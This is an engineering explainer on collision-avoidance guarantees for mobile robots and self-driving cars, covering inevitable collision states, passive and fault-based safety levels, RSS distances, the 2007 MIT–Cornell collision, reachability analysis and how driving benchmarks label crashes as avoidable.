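A finite horizon is enough if the simulated trajectory ends in a collision-free invariant set, such as a standstill among fixed objects. Standing still beyond the last plate of the compactor also qualifies, since the robot knows no further plate is coming. Running the simulation until it reaches such a set is therefore better than choosing a number of seconds in advance.

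A finite horizon cannot rule out later collisions if an object can still reach the robot where its trajectory ends. It can still support a weaker guarantee, such as passive motion safety, which means that the robot will have stopped before anything hits it. For this, the robot has to predict other people's movements only until it comes to rest. The robot vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second takes 2.86 seconds to stop. A person moving at up to 2 metres per second can cover 5.7 metres in that time, so the robot has to keep clear of 8 per cent of the hall's floor instead of all of it. A tour-guide robot travelling at 1 metre per second and braking gently, at 1 metre per second squared, has to allow for only 2 metres of movement by each person.

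The speed bound affects whether the robot is usable and when its guarantee holds. For a sprinter at 8 metres per second, the disc covers the whole hall within a horizon of 2.86 seconds. Assuming 2 metres per second makes the robot usable, but the guarantee fails as soon as someone runs.

### Being faster, or having enough warning

Absolute safety becomes possible again if the designer can make stronger assumptions about the obstacles, such as that the robot can outrun them. The disc around the person in the hall grows at 2 metres per second, so a robot that can travel at 3 metres per second could stay ahead of it forever on an endless open field. With many obstacles the robot cannot simply drive away, but speed still helps. Bouraine and colleagues credit Reif and Sharir with showing that in three dimensions a robot can always avoid a collision if it is faster than every obstacle. They also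 cite a result by Lumelsky and Tiwari for robots in the plane, which requires the robot's top speed to be a multiple of the obstacles' top speed.

Matveev, Hoy and Savkin (2014), in *Reactive Kinematic Navigation among Moving and Deforming Obstacles with Global Proofs*, prove a more detailed result for the plane. Their obstacles may turn, bend and change direction without warning. A robot can escape an obstacle from any starting distance, however small, only if no point on the obstacle's edge moves outwards faster than the robot's top speed. If the robot's top speed exceeds the outward speed of every such point by some fixed margin, and the obstacles never touch or merge, a simple steering rule prevents every collision.

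The rule needs no prediction and no horizon. The robot measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction and heads for its goal if the way is clear. If not, it aims to one side of the obstacle's edge. Close to the obstacle, the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the edge must be greater than $\arcsin(v_o/v)$, where $v$ is the robot's top speed and $v_o$ is the greatest speed at which the edge can move outwards. If the edge can move at half the robot's speed, this angle is 30 degrees. At 30 degrees the robot moves sideways at half its own speed, which only matches the edge, so it needs a larger angle to get past.

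Avoiding collisions does not guarantee progress. Matveev and colleagues describe rows of long, staggered walls drifting slowly towards a robot, which has to go round each in turn. If the walls are more than about ten times as long as the gaps between them, even a robot ten times as fast as the walls loses ground. Round obstacles are easier to get past. A robot four times as fast as the obstacles always makes progress if the gaps are wider than 6 per cent of an obstacle's diameter, and one twice as fast needs gaps of about a quarter of the diameter.

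The proof also assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. In a simulation, the rule worked with a limited turning rate, but the proof still does not cover cars. The proof further assumes that obstacles will not close a gap while the robot is in it, but two people can do this.

A slower robot can still be safe if it has enough warning. Suppose an object with a radius of 2 metres flies straight at a small robot at 10 metres per second, and the robot can move at only 1 metre per second. The robot needs 2 seconds to get out of the way, so the object must first appear at least 20 metres away. With several objects, the robot may need more time, because it may have to leave the path of one without entering that of another. Bouraine and colleagues cite a proof that in the plane a robot can always avoid such "asteroids" if and only if they appear beyond a "threat horizon", a distance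 that depends on their number, sizes and speeds.

They find these results very interesting but point out that the assumptions rarely hold in the real world. A designer can sometimes make them hold, for example by limiting the speed of every other vehicle in a warehouse, but nobody can do this on a motorway, where the other cars are as fast as the robot car and already only a few metres away. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) describes a car surrounded by others that are all driving at the same speed. Any of the other drivers could deliberately cause a collision, and the car in the middle could not prevent it by looking further ahead.

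## Choosing a guarantee that can be kept

No controller can rule out every collision for a car surrounded by others, so a designer who wants a proof has to guarantee something weaker than absolute motion safety. In a talk abstract from Robotics: Science and Systems' *Guaranteeing Motion Safety for Robots* (2011), L'Espérance, Kazemi and Gupta argue that common indoor situations also make absolute safety impossible to guarantee, even where nothing can trap the robot. They attribute much of this to people the robot's sensors cannot see.

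### Four levels of motion safety

Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, who were developing a self-driving passenger car in Zurich, introduced two weaker levels in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (2009). Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues added another, passive orientation safety, in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016). The table lists the strongest guarantee first.

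| Level | What it guarantees | What the designer must know or assume about others | Collisions it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No collision ever happens | Their future motion, or speed limits that always let the robot get away | None |
| Passive friendly | The robot is at rest if a collision happens, and the other party had room to stop | Top speed, braking power and reaction time | With others who could have stopped but did not |
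| Passive | The robot is at rest if a collision happens | Top speed | Any collision with the robot at rest, even one that the other party could not avoid |
| Passive orientation | The same, but only for objects that the robot could see | Top speed, and that whoever approaches unseen will keep clear | As for passive safety, and also with unseen objects while the robot is moving |

Maček and colleagues explain the difference between passive and passive friendly safety with a railway example. A passively safe robot may drive onto the track, because it would have time to stop before a train hit it, but the train might not be able to stop in time. A train travelling at 80 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 250 metres to stop, and another 44 if the driver takes two seconds to react. A passive friendly robot would have to stay off the track whenever a train could be within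 that total distance.

This stronger guarantee helps only if the others want to avoid a collision, which Bouraine and colleagues think is true in many situations. The designer also has to know how well the others can brake, which is harder to find out than their top speed.

Passive orientation safety is meant for robots that cannot see in every direction. If something is close behind a moving robot, passive safety requires the robot to stop, although driving away would be more sensible. Mitsch and colleagues therefore make the robot responsible for what is in front of and beside it, and others responsible for not running into it from behind. In return, the robot has to stay inside the region it can observe. This division suits a road with lanes better than a crowded square.

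### Braking inevitable collision states

To guarantee passive safety, a monitor needs a test like the one for inevitable collision states (ICS), but only for trajectories that end with the robot at rest. Let $\Phi_b(s)$ be the set of control inputs that bring the robot from state $s$ to a halt, and let $t_\phi$ be the time that input $\phi$ takes to do so. Bouraine and colleagues define a braking ICS like this, in the notation used earlier:

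$$s \text{ is a braking ICS} \iff \forall \phi \in \Phi_b(s),\ \exists t \in [0, t_\phi):\ \phi(s,t) \text{ is a collision state at time } t$$

The condition on time changes only in that it now covers the interval $[0, t_\phi)$, which ends when the robot stops. Later collisions don't count towards a braking ICS, so the look-ahead horizon is finite and the monitor can end each simulation when the robot comes to rest. If the monitor tests a list of braking manoeuvres, its horizon is the longest stopping time on the list. As with an ordinary ICS, a short list can cause false alarms but cannot cause the monitor to miss a braking ICS.

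A state can be an ICS without being a braking ICS. The robot vehicle in the earlier example was in such a state, because it could stop before the approaching object hit it but could not escape.

A car can also be in a braking ICS without being in an ICS. Suppose a car with a top speed of 30 metres per second is doing 20 on a clear single-lane road, and a lorry 20 metres behind is doing 30 and will not brake. The car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and stay just ahead of the lorry forever, so it is not in an ICS. But it cannot stop without being hit first, so it is in a braking ICS. A passively safe controller would never have let the car get into this state, even though the car can still escape.

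### Safe distances with machine-checked proofs

Mitsch and colleagues worked out how much distance a robot must keep for each kind of safety. They then proved that these distances are sufficient, using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. Their robot drives forwards along curves. In each control cycle it may brake fully, stay where it is if it has already stopped, or choose a new curve and accelerate. It may accelerate only if its distance to every obstacle exceeds a limit $D$. The static limit applies when nothing else moves:

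$$D_{\text{static}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\left(v\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

$$D_{\text{passive}} = D_{\text{static}} + \frac{Vv}{b} + V\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)$$

$$D_{\text{friendly}} = D_{\text{passive}} + \frac{V^2}{2b_o} + \tau V$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $b$ is its braking deceleration, $A$ is its maximum acceleration, and $\varepsilon$ is the longest it can take to make its next decision. The others move at up to $V$, take at most $\tau$ to react, and can brake at $b_o$ or harder.

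Suppose a tour-guide robot is travelling at 1 metre per second. It can brake and accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and it makes a new decision at least every tenth of a second. Visitors walk at up to 2 metres per second, react within a second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared.

| Term | What it allows for | Static | Passive | Passive friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v^2/2b$ | The robot's braking distance from its present speed | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
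| $(1+A/b)(v\varepsilon+A\varepsilon^2/2)$ | The robot's travel before its next decision, and the extra braking distance after accelerating | 0.21 m | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| $Vv/b$ | The visitor's approach while the robot brakes from its present speed | – | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| $V\varepsilon(1+A/b)$ | The visitor's approach during the delay and the extra braking time | – | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |
| $V^2/2b_o$ | The visitor's own stopping distance | – | – | 1.00 m |
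| $\tau V$ | The visitor's travel before reacting | – | – | 2.00 m |
| **Total** | | **0.71 m** | **3.11 m** | **6.11 m** |

Most of the passive distance comes from the visitor's movement. The robot can reduce that distance by slowing down, because it then needs less time to stop. When a visitor is 1.5 metres away, the robot may still accelerate if it is moving slower than about 0.45 metres per second. It can start from rest if nobody is within 41 centimetres.

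Slowing down helps much less with passive friendly safety, because the visitor's stopping distance and reaction time don't depend on the robot's speed. Even a stationary robot can start moving only if nobody is within 3.41 metres. In a room with one visitor for every 10 square metres, three or four people would usually be closer than that, so the passive friendly robot would hardly ever move, while the passively safe one could still creep through the crowd.

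Maček and colleagues use an even stricter definition for braking, which requires the robot's braking path to stay clear for its own braking time plus the longest braking time of anyone nearby. If the prediction includes the visitor walking on at full speed during that extra time, the allowance for braking is 2 metres instead of 1. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative and could take account of how a particular object moves.

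The proofs of Mitsch and colleagues leave the speeds, delays and decelerations as symbols, so they hold for any values the designer enters. For a sprinter at 8 metres per second, the passive distance is 10.3 metres and the passive friendly distance is 34.3 metres. The designer can also use a lower braking deceleration for a wet floor. To simplify the proof, the robot measures distance as the larger of the two separations along perpendicular axes. A visitor standing diagonally to these axes may therefore have to be up to 4.4 metres away instead of 3.11. A theorem prover cannot check whether the values are right, or whether the real robot behaves like the model.

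### What the liveness proofs add

The proofs discussed so far show that nothing bad ever happens, whichever permitted action the robot takes. A *liveness* proof shows that at least one course of events leads to something good. Passive friendly safety needs both kinds of proof, because the robot must always be able to stop without a collision, and once it has stopped, the other party must have at least one way to stop too.

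The second part would be trivial if obstacles could stop instantly, as they can in Mitsch and colleagues' simplest model. For this proof, they use more realistic obstacles that have to slow down gradually.

They also use liveness proofs to show that, under stated conditions, a robot can reach waypoints and cross intersections while obeying its safety rules. Without such a proof, a controller that never releases the brakes could pass every safety test. But the proof applies only under those conditions, which a crowd of visitors may not meet.

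### Is passive safety worth having?

Fraichard sums up the case for passive safety as "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". To guarantee passive safety, the robot needs only an upper limit on the speed of other moving objects, not a prediction of where they are going.

The defenders also argue that if every moving object is passively safe, no collisions happen. Bouraine and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If two passively safe robots collided, at least one would have to be moving, since two robots at rest cannot run into each other. But a passively safe robot is always at rest when it collides, so the collision cannot happen. The proof holds for any number of robots.

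This result is useful in a warehouse where one company controls every vehicle. Fraichard extends it to people, arguing that they also try to avoid collisions, but trying isn't enough for the proof. A visitor who walks backwards to take a photograph doesn't want to bump into anyone, but she isn't passively safe.

Drivers aren't passively safe either. On a country road, two cars doing 80 km/h in opposite directions may pass within 2 metres of each other. To be passively safe, each would have to be at rest before the other could swerve into it, so they would practically have to stop to pass. If everyone on the road met the theorem's condition, there would be no collisions, but roads could carry very little traffic.

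Under this definition, a robot at rest is also always passively safe, even if something is hitting it, as Bouraine and colleagues state explicitly. Its braking time is zero, so the interval in which a collision would count is empty. In their simulations, they had to bias their navigation program, PassAvoid, toward controls that kept the robot moving, because the easiest way to be passively safe was to brake and stay put.

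Mitsch and colleagues object that a passively safe robot can "go kamikaze" by stopping where others cannot avoid it. They still see some value in being at rest, because it keeps the impact small. This is true of a head-on collision between two cars, each travelling at 20 metres per second. If one stops in time, the closing speed falls from 40 to 20 metres per second, and the impact energy falls to a quarter because it is proportional to the square of the closing speed.

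But stopping makes a collision from behind worse. If a lorry travelling at 30 metres per second hits a car travelling at 20, the closing speed is 10 metres per second. If the car has stopped, the closing speed is 30 and the impact has nine times the energy, yet only this collision counts as safe under the guarantee.

Passive safety is therefore a reasonable goal for a slow indoor robot. A visitor who walks into a stationary robot will probably come to little harm, and most visitors can step round it. Passive safety is a poor goal for a machine that shares its space with trains or fast lorries.

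### Guarantees defined by fault

The two cars on the country road can pass each other because each driver expects the other to stay in lane. Some safety proofs use such expectations as assumptions. They show that the car will not be to blame for a collision, though it could still be in one. Mitsch and colleagues likewise call a robot safe if it can never be to blame for a collision.

*Not-at-fault planning*, developed by Sean Vaskov, Shreyas Kousik and their co-authors, is similar to passive safety. In its basic form, a robot is not at fault if it never hits anything while moving. Each of its plans ends with a stop, and if the robot cannot find a new plan in time, it carries out the stop from its previous plan. The guarantee holds only if the predictions include whatever other agents actually do.

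Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and their co-authors developed *legal safety*, which uses traffic law to narrow those predictions. The car allows for every movement that the law permits other road users to make, and always keeps a fallback trajectory that would avoid a collision whichever of them occurs. On the country road, it would plan for the oncoming car to brake or accelerate, but not to cross the centre line illegally. If the other driver crosses it anyway, a collision may follow, but the self-driving car will not have caused it.

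*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, replaces general expectations with formulas. Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car ahead. It is closely related to the static limit of Mitsch and colleagues:

$$D_{\text{RSS}} = D_{\text{static}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The car behind needs the full static distance to stop, where $\varepsilon$ is now its response time. The car in front, which travels at speed $v_f$ and can brake at no more than $b_f$, also moves forward while it stops, so the rule subtracts its braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

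Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The car behind responds within half a second, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until then, and afterwards brakes at 6. It needs 95 metres to stop, which is the static distance. If the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it travels 56 metres before it stops, so RSS requires a gap of 39 metres. Passive safety would require a gap of 265 metres to every vehicle that can travel at 30 metres per second, including those in other lanes. Only the RSS distance is realistic on a busy motorway.

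The shorter distance depends on how hard the designer assumes the car ahead might brake. If the designer assumes 6 metres per second squared instead of 8, the gap falls to 20 metres. If the car ahead hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, even 39 metres is far too short. In the worst case allowed by the figures above, the car behind would hit the wreck at about 94 km/h, even though its manufacturer could show that it had kept the required distance.

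To keep cars from ignoring other people's mistakes, RSS also requires them to avoid a collision if they can do so without causing another. Its developers argue that no collisions happen if everyone follows the rules. This is the same kind of result as the passive safety theorem, but its condition is easier to meet because cars can obey the rules and still drive at normal speeds.

### The MIT–Cornell collision

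All these guarantees depend on the machine recognising the other party as something that moves. In 2007, two driverless cars, MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet, collided after this recognition failed. They were competing in the Urban Challenge, a race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Eleven driverless cars shared the roads of a former air base in California with cars driven by people. Talos and Skynet collided at low speed, and both finished the race with only minor scrapes.

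*Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of their work, cites a collision between two competitors as one reason to take motion safety seriously. After the collision, members of both teams studied the vehicles' logs together and published *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008).

Every trajectory Talos considered ended at a place where it could stop, and if its chosen trajectory became unusable, it could fall back on another that brought it to a controlled stop. But its obstacle tracker treated an object as moving only if its speed exceeded 3 metres per second, so a car moving at walking pace was treated as a fixed obstacle. The MIT team had set the threshold this high because Talos's changing viewpoint as it drove could make stationary objects appear to move.

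Talos was using something like the static distance formula where it needed the passive one. Suppose a car is travelling at 3 metres per second, can brake at 6 metres per second squared and accelerate at 2, and makes a decision every tenth of a second. It needs to stay 1.2 metres from a fixed obstacle. If the obstacle is actually another car approaching at 3 metres per second, the first car needs 3.1 metres.

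Talos had been in a similar collision about an hour and a half earlier, with a car called Caroline. Caroline was standing still near the exit of an open area, then drove slowly towards Talos. Talos had a fence on its left and, according to its software, a fixed obstacle on its right, so it tried to drive between them. As Caroline advanced, Talos kept shifting its path to the left. Just before the collision, Talos had no usable path and made an emergency stop, but it still had momentum and Caroline was still moving forward.

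Fletcher and colleagues identify three factors that contributed to the collision with Skynet. Errors in matching sensor readings to objects left slow-moving vehicles undetected and created phantom obstacles. The software failed to anticipate what the other vehicle would do. The motion planning gave too much weight to staying in lane and too little to the closeness of another car.

Both teams had designed their cars to avoid collisions, but the case shows that this isn't enough for the theorem about passive safety to apply. A car that treats a moving vehicle as stationary isn't passively safe, however carefully it plans its stops.

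The collision also shows a problem with guarantees based on fault. Fletcher and colleagues found root causes in the design of both systems, so neither team could simply blame the other. A monitor that judged fault from Talos's own tracking data would probably have found Talos not at fault, because that data showed a slow car as a fixed obstacle.

A human driver in the same race was more cautious. Earlier in the day, Skynet had ended up facing oncoming traffic while trying to pass a queue. A driverless car called Ben got past it without leaving the road, but the human driver of the car behind Ben mounted the kerb to leave more room in case Skynet moved. The designers of Talos could have made it similarly cautious by assuming that every unidentified obstacle might move at up to 3 metres per second, but Talos would then also have slowed down near every parked car and concrete barrier.

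## Running the check on a moving robot

A robot has to check its state within every control cycle, among obstacles whose movements it doesn't know. Bouraine and colleagues built a checker for braking inevitable collision states (ICS), which their navigation program PassAvoid relies on. They adapted the checker from one that Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard published in 2008 for ordinary ICS.

### The checking algorithm

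The checker applies the formula for several obstacles in five steps:

1. Choose a short list of braking manoeuvres.
2. For each manoeuvre and each obstacle, compute the states from which the robot would hit that obstacle before stopping.
3. For each manoeuvre, unite these sets over all obstacles.
4. Intersect the results over all manoeuvres.
5. Check whether the robot's own state is in the intersection.

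Checking only a short list of manoeuvres is safe because it can only add false alarms. Bouraine and colleagues use nine manoeuvres for a car-like robot. All brake at the full 7 metres per second squared, and each turns the front wheels at a different constant rate.

The second step takes the most computation. This robot's state consists of five numbers: two for its position, and one each for its heading, speed and steering angle. With 100 possible values for each number, there are 10 billion states. The checker therefore works on a *two-dimensional slice*. It fixes the heading, speed and steering angle at their present values and varies only the position, which leaves 10,000 states.

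Within a slice, the lost states are easy to draw, because a manoeuvre follows the same path from every starting position, only shifted. Suppose a round robot with a radius of 2.5 metres is travelling at 15 metres per second and brakes in a straight line, stopping after 16.1 metres. It touches a fixed obstacle of the same size when their centres are 5 metres apart. The starting positions from which the robot would be touching the obstacle after $t$ seconds form a disc of radius 5 metres, shifted back from the obstacle by the distance the robot travels in that time. Together, the discs for all times form a strip 10 metres wide and 26 metres long. If the obstacle may also move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, the discs grow as they shift, and the last has a radius of 9.3 metres.

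Graphics cards are good at drawing such shapes. The checker treats the slice as an image in which each pixel is a position, and gives each manoeuvre its own colour. For each manoeuvre, it draws the shapes for all obstacles in that colour, which produces their union because painting a pixel twice has the same effect as painting it once. Bitwise logical operations on the colours then produce the intersection across manoeuvres. In effect, each pixel carries nine yes-or-no marks, one per manoeuvre, and turns black if all nine manoeuvres fail from that position. The checker only has to read the colour of the pixel at the robot's position. Pixels and time steps have a finite size, so a strict guarantee requires drawing the obstacles slightly larger than they are.

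The checker also leaves out everything beyond the edge of the robot's field of view. This is safe because the robot would have to cross that edge before hitting anything hidden, and the prediction already includes every point on the edge as an object that may be moving towards the robot.

### One time step of PassAvoid

PassAvoid chooses an acceleration and a steering rate, and holds them constant for one time step. It makes the choice like this:

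1. It lists candidate controls, spaced regularly between the robot's limits.
2. It runs the checker on the present state and adds the first control of every braking manoeuvre that passed.
3. It discards each candidate that could lead to a collision during the coming step.
4. It runs the checker on the state that each remaining candidate leads to, and discards the candidate if that state is a braking ICS.
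5. It applies one of the controls that are left.

Many avoidance methods sample controls as in the first step, and can miss the only safe one. The second step prevents this. Suppose a braking manoeuvre with controls $u_1, u_2, \ldots, u_n$ passes the check in the present state. After one step of $u_1$, the robot can still carry out $u_2, \ldots, u_n$, the rest of the same collision-free path. The new state is therefore not a braking ICS, so $u_1$, which the second step put on the list, is admissible.

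Each safe state thus leads to another. A robot at rest is passively safe by definition, so a robot that starts at rest always has an admissible control, even if that control is only to stay where it is.

This argument assumes the prediction stays fixed, but a real robot makes a new one from every scan. The new prediction is usually less pessimistic, because the scan narrows each object's position to one of the places it could have reached. However, a passing object can hide ground that the robot has just seen to be empty. A checker that uses only the latest scan may then reject a manoeuvre it accepted one step earlier, even though nothing could have reached that ground in time. To always have a safe control, the robot should also store the last manoeuvre that passed, as the monitor of Mehmood and colleagues does.

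### The compactor and the blind crowd

Bouraine and colleagues tested PassAvoid in simulation, giving it only the other objects' top speed. In the first test, the robot was on a line between a fixed object and one moving towards it. A collision was unavoidable, so the robot started in an ICS, though not in a braking ICS. As the moving object approached, PassAvoid slowed the robot, stopped it and reversed it, then slowed it to a stop again near the fixed object. The moving object hit the stationary robot at 7 seconds.

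The second test is a "blind crowd" of 22 discs, each 5 metres across, which move at up to 15 metres per second and react to nothing. The robot has the same top speed. In several runs, the robot was at rest whenever a collision happened. Bouraine and colleagues don't give the number of collisions, and they describe the simulations as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that PassAvoid sometimes drives the robot into an avoidable collision because it plans only one step ahead, and they suggest extending it to plan several steps towards a goal.

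With objects this fast, passive safety tightly limits the robot's speed. If an object might be coming straight at it, the robot can travel at no more than 2.2 metres per second when the gap is 5 metres, and 7.5 metres per second when the gap is 20 metres.

One check took 49 milliseconds on average with 4 objects, 101 with 10, 123 with 17 and 138 with 22, on a laptop with a 1.6 GHz processor. PassAvoid needs a separate check for every candidate that gets past the third step, because each candidate leads to a different heading, speed or steering angle, and so to a different slice. With 15 candidates and 22 objects, one decision would take about 2 seconds, during which a robot travelling at 15 metres per second would cover about 31 metres.

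A real robot keeps moving while the computer works, whereas a simulation can pause. The checks don't depend on each other, so a modern computer can run many of them at once. Bouraine and colleagues were working on a faster version. A designer should still measure the longest checking time rather than the average, because the guarantee holds only if the robot gets an answer in every cycle.

### Computing the whole set

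A checker with nine manoeuvres cannot tell whether a tenth would have worked. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* avoids this problem by considering every possible control at every moment. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from the machine to the nearest obstacle in state $s$, counted as negative if the machine is inside the obstacle. If the obstacles are fixed, the *value function* is

$$V(s) = \max_{\phi \in \Phi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(\phi(s,t))$$

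The inner part is the smallest clearance along one trajectory, and the outer part is the largest such clearance over all control inputs. If $V(s)$ is negative, every control input leads to a collision, so $s$ is an ICS. If it is positive, at least one control input keeps the machine clear forever.

Suppose a car is heading for a wide wall at 20 metres per second and, like the earlier robot vehicle, needs 28.6 metres to brake. Here $V$ is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. At 40 metres from the wall, $V$ is 11.4 metres. At 25 metres, it is −3.6 metres, so a collision is certain even though the road ahead is still clear.

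In more complicated cases, a computer works out $V$ in rounds. It starts with $V_0 = \ell$ and then repeats

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min\big(\ell(s),\ \max_u V_k(s_u)\big)$$

where $s_u$ is the state that the machine reaches after one time step with control $u$. Each round extends the look-ahead horizon by one step. For the car 25 metres from the wall and a step of one second, the rounds give these values:

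| Look-ahead horizon | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 25.0 m |
| 1 s | 8.5 m |
| 2 s | −1.0 m |
| 3 s | −3.6 m |
| 4 s | −3.6 m |

The value stops changing once the car has come to rest. When the value has stopped changing for every state, it holds for an infinite horizon.

The drawback is that the computer needs a value for every point on a grid covering all the states. With 100 points for each number in the state, the car and the wall need 10,000 values. The car-like robot, with its five numbers, needs 10 billion, or about 40 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 13 numbers, such as a drone that can tilt and spin, needs $10^{26}$ values, which is far too many to store.

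The result also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) notes that it takes too much computation to recalculate each time a robot observes new surroundings.

### Learned approximations

Derajić does the heavy computation in advance. A neural network trains on many solved examples, and on the robot it turns the latest observation into an approximate value function. In *model predictive control*, the controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. Each plan must end in a state that is safe according to this function, so the controller can account for later dangers even when its plans are short. The network can also serve as a *control barrier function* in a safety filter, which changes any command that would make the value fall too quickly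 towards zero.

In simulations and in experiments with real ground robots and drones, these methods avoided collisions better than methods based on distance alone or on hand-designed rules. The advantage was clearest with short planning horizons and moving obstacles.

Part of the design has a guarantee that doesn't depend on training. The smallest clearance along a trajectory can never be larger than the present clearance, so $V(s)$ never exceeds $\ell(s)$. Derajić therefore writes the value as

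$$V(s) = \ell(s) - c(s), \qquad c(s) \ge 0$$

and lets the network learn only the correction $c$. The controller computes $\ell$ directly, and the design prevents $c$ from being negative. Inside an obstacle $\ell$ is negative, so the predicted value is negative too, however badly the network has learned. The predicted safe set therefore never includes a position inside a known obstacle.

But a collision checker that ignores motion can guarantee this too. For the car 25 metres from the wall, the right correction is 28.6 metres. If the network outputs 20, the predicted value is 25 − 20 = +5, and the controller treats a lost state as safe. Unlike a test with a short list of manoeuvres, the network can err in either direction even if the obstacles are predicted correctly. Derajić therefore calls the learned functions "barrier candidates". For a firm guarantee, a designer would have to add a check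 that doesn't depend on the network, such as simulating the fallback before each command.

To handle a varying number of moving obstacles, Derajić learns a value for the robot and one obstacle, then combines the values for all the obstacles. This saves a great deal of computation, but the single-obstacle values don't contain enough information to recognise every ICS. The car between the two lorries could have avoided either lorry alone, so both of its values would be positive even though a collision was certain.

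Another of Derajić's methods avoids the grid, so it also works for machines with more complicated states. For many machines, the best control at any moment is at a corner of the permitted range. If a car's acceleration and steering rate have separate limits, the four corners are full braking or full acceleration, each with the wheels turning left or right at the maximum rate. A computer can search sequences of these corners instead of all possible controls. Ten steps with four corners give about a million sequences, which modern hardware can evaluate in parallel. The network is then trained on the resulting values instead of grid solutions, with a penalty for violating the Hamilton–Jacobi equations. Derajić used the method for systems with up to 13 numbers in their state, but the network's output is still only an approximation.

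### Labelling crashes in driving tests

Developers who test driving software also need to know whether a simulated crash was already unavoidable when the software could first react. If it was, they can learn little from it about how well the software drives. Two papers from 2026 use simple rules to decide whether a crash was unavoidable.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) insert images of pedestrians and stationary cars into recordings of real drives, in the path the recorded car went on to take. They test whether six driving models, which plan a path from camera images, avoid an object that the recorded car would have reached in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. They label a collision unavoidable if braking at up to 8 metres per second squared along the recorded path could not have prevented it.

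For a car moving at constant speed $v$ towards a stationary object, this rule reduces to simple arithmetic. If the car would reach the object after time $\tau$, it is $v\tau$ away and needs $v^2/2a$ to stop, so it can stop in time if $v < 2a\tau$. The limit is 8 metres per second (29 km/h) when $\tau$ is half a second, and 58 km/h when it is one second. None of the recorded cars exceeded 40 km/h, which explains why all the collisions labelled unavoidable were in the half-second tests. They made up 22 per cent of those tests in one dataset and 28 per cent in the other.

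The rule can be wrong in both directions. It allows no time to react. If a car doing 25 km/h is half a second, or 3.5 metres, from the object and needs 3.0 metres to stop, the rule counts the collision as avoidable. But if the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, the car needs 3.7 metres, so it can't stop in time.

The rule also ignores steering, so it can label a collision unavoidable when the car could have swerved. In the simulations in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), steering raised the share of collisions avoided by 36 percentage points. But with 0.7 seconds or less before impact, no strategy avoided more than 27 per cent of collisions, so ignoring steering probably causes few errors in the half-second tests.

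One result in *ReactBench-AD* may be such an error. The AutoVLA model avoided the inserted car in one of more than 3,000 half-second tests. This success disappears when Theodoridis and colleagues exclude the collisions that the rule labels unavoidable, so the model apparently avoided one of them. It may have planned a swerve, or it may have planned a path that no real car could follow. The benchmark can't show which, because it joins the planned points with straight lines and doesn't simulate the vehicle.

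These errors hardly affect the paper's conclusion that the models react too weakly. Excluding the collisions labelled unavoidable changes the measured improvement by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the models also hit most of the objects they had two seconds to avoid.

The label matters more in *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), where it is one of the main results. Two language models write scenarios in which other cars provoke a crash with a simulated self-driving car, and a good scenario is one where the self-driving car could have avoided the crash. The rule looks at sampled moments in the last two seconds before the collision. It labels the collision avoidable if, at any of these moments, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side, or more clear road ahead than

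$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5 \text{ metres}, \qquad a = 6.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

By this rule, 39.80 per cent of the collisions were avoidable when the car's target speed was 60 mph, and 80.27 per cent when it was 48 mph. At 60 mph with a learned controller instead of the simulator's built-in one, 84.06 per cent were avoidable. The rule requires 57 metres of clear road at 60 mph and 37 at 48 mph, so it is easier to meet at the lower speed. Speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because about 31 per cent of the collisions in scenarios from PAFOT, an older search program, were avoidable at each speed.

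The phrase "at any of these moments" makes the rule broad. Suppose the car is doing 48 mph with 40 metres of clear road, and a second later another car cuts in just in front of it. The rule labels the crash avoidable because the car had room to stop before the other one moved over, even though it had no reason to brake then. A collision from behind can also count as avoidable if the road ahead is clear, although braking would make it worse.

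The rule can also miss a way out. A car with 4 metres of space beside it fails the sideways test, although moving 2 metres might be enough. If another vehicle is crossing its path, the car may only need to slow down a little to let it pass. Ghazal and colleagues call their rule a heuristic and say it is no substitute for reachability analysis. Their percentages are reasonable for rough comparisons between methods, but they don't measure how many crashes a better driver would have prevented.

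*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a scenario as avoidable only if it can produce a trajectory that keeps the car on the road and avoids contact with every other vehicle, except one that hits the car from behind. The car must also keep its original controls at first, to allow for a driver's reaction delay.

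The search for this trajectory uses the attacking car's future motion, which a driver wouldn't know. The paper therefore also tests a fixed braking response that doesn't depend on that information. If braking works, a driver could have avoided the crash without predicting what the attacker would do. If only the computed trajectory works, the car was not in an ICS, but a driver might have needed luck to find that trajectory.

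## Stopping a road vehicle: when and where

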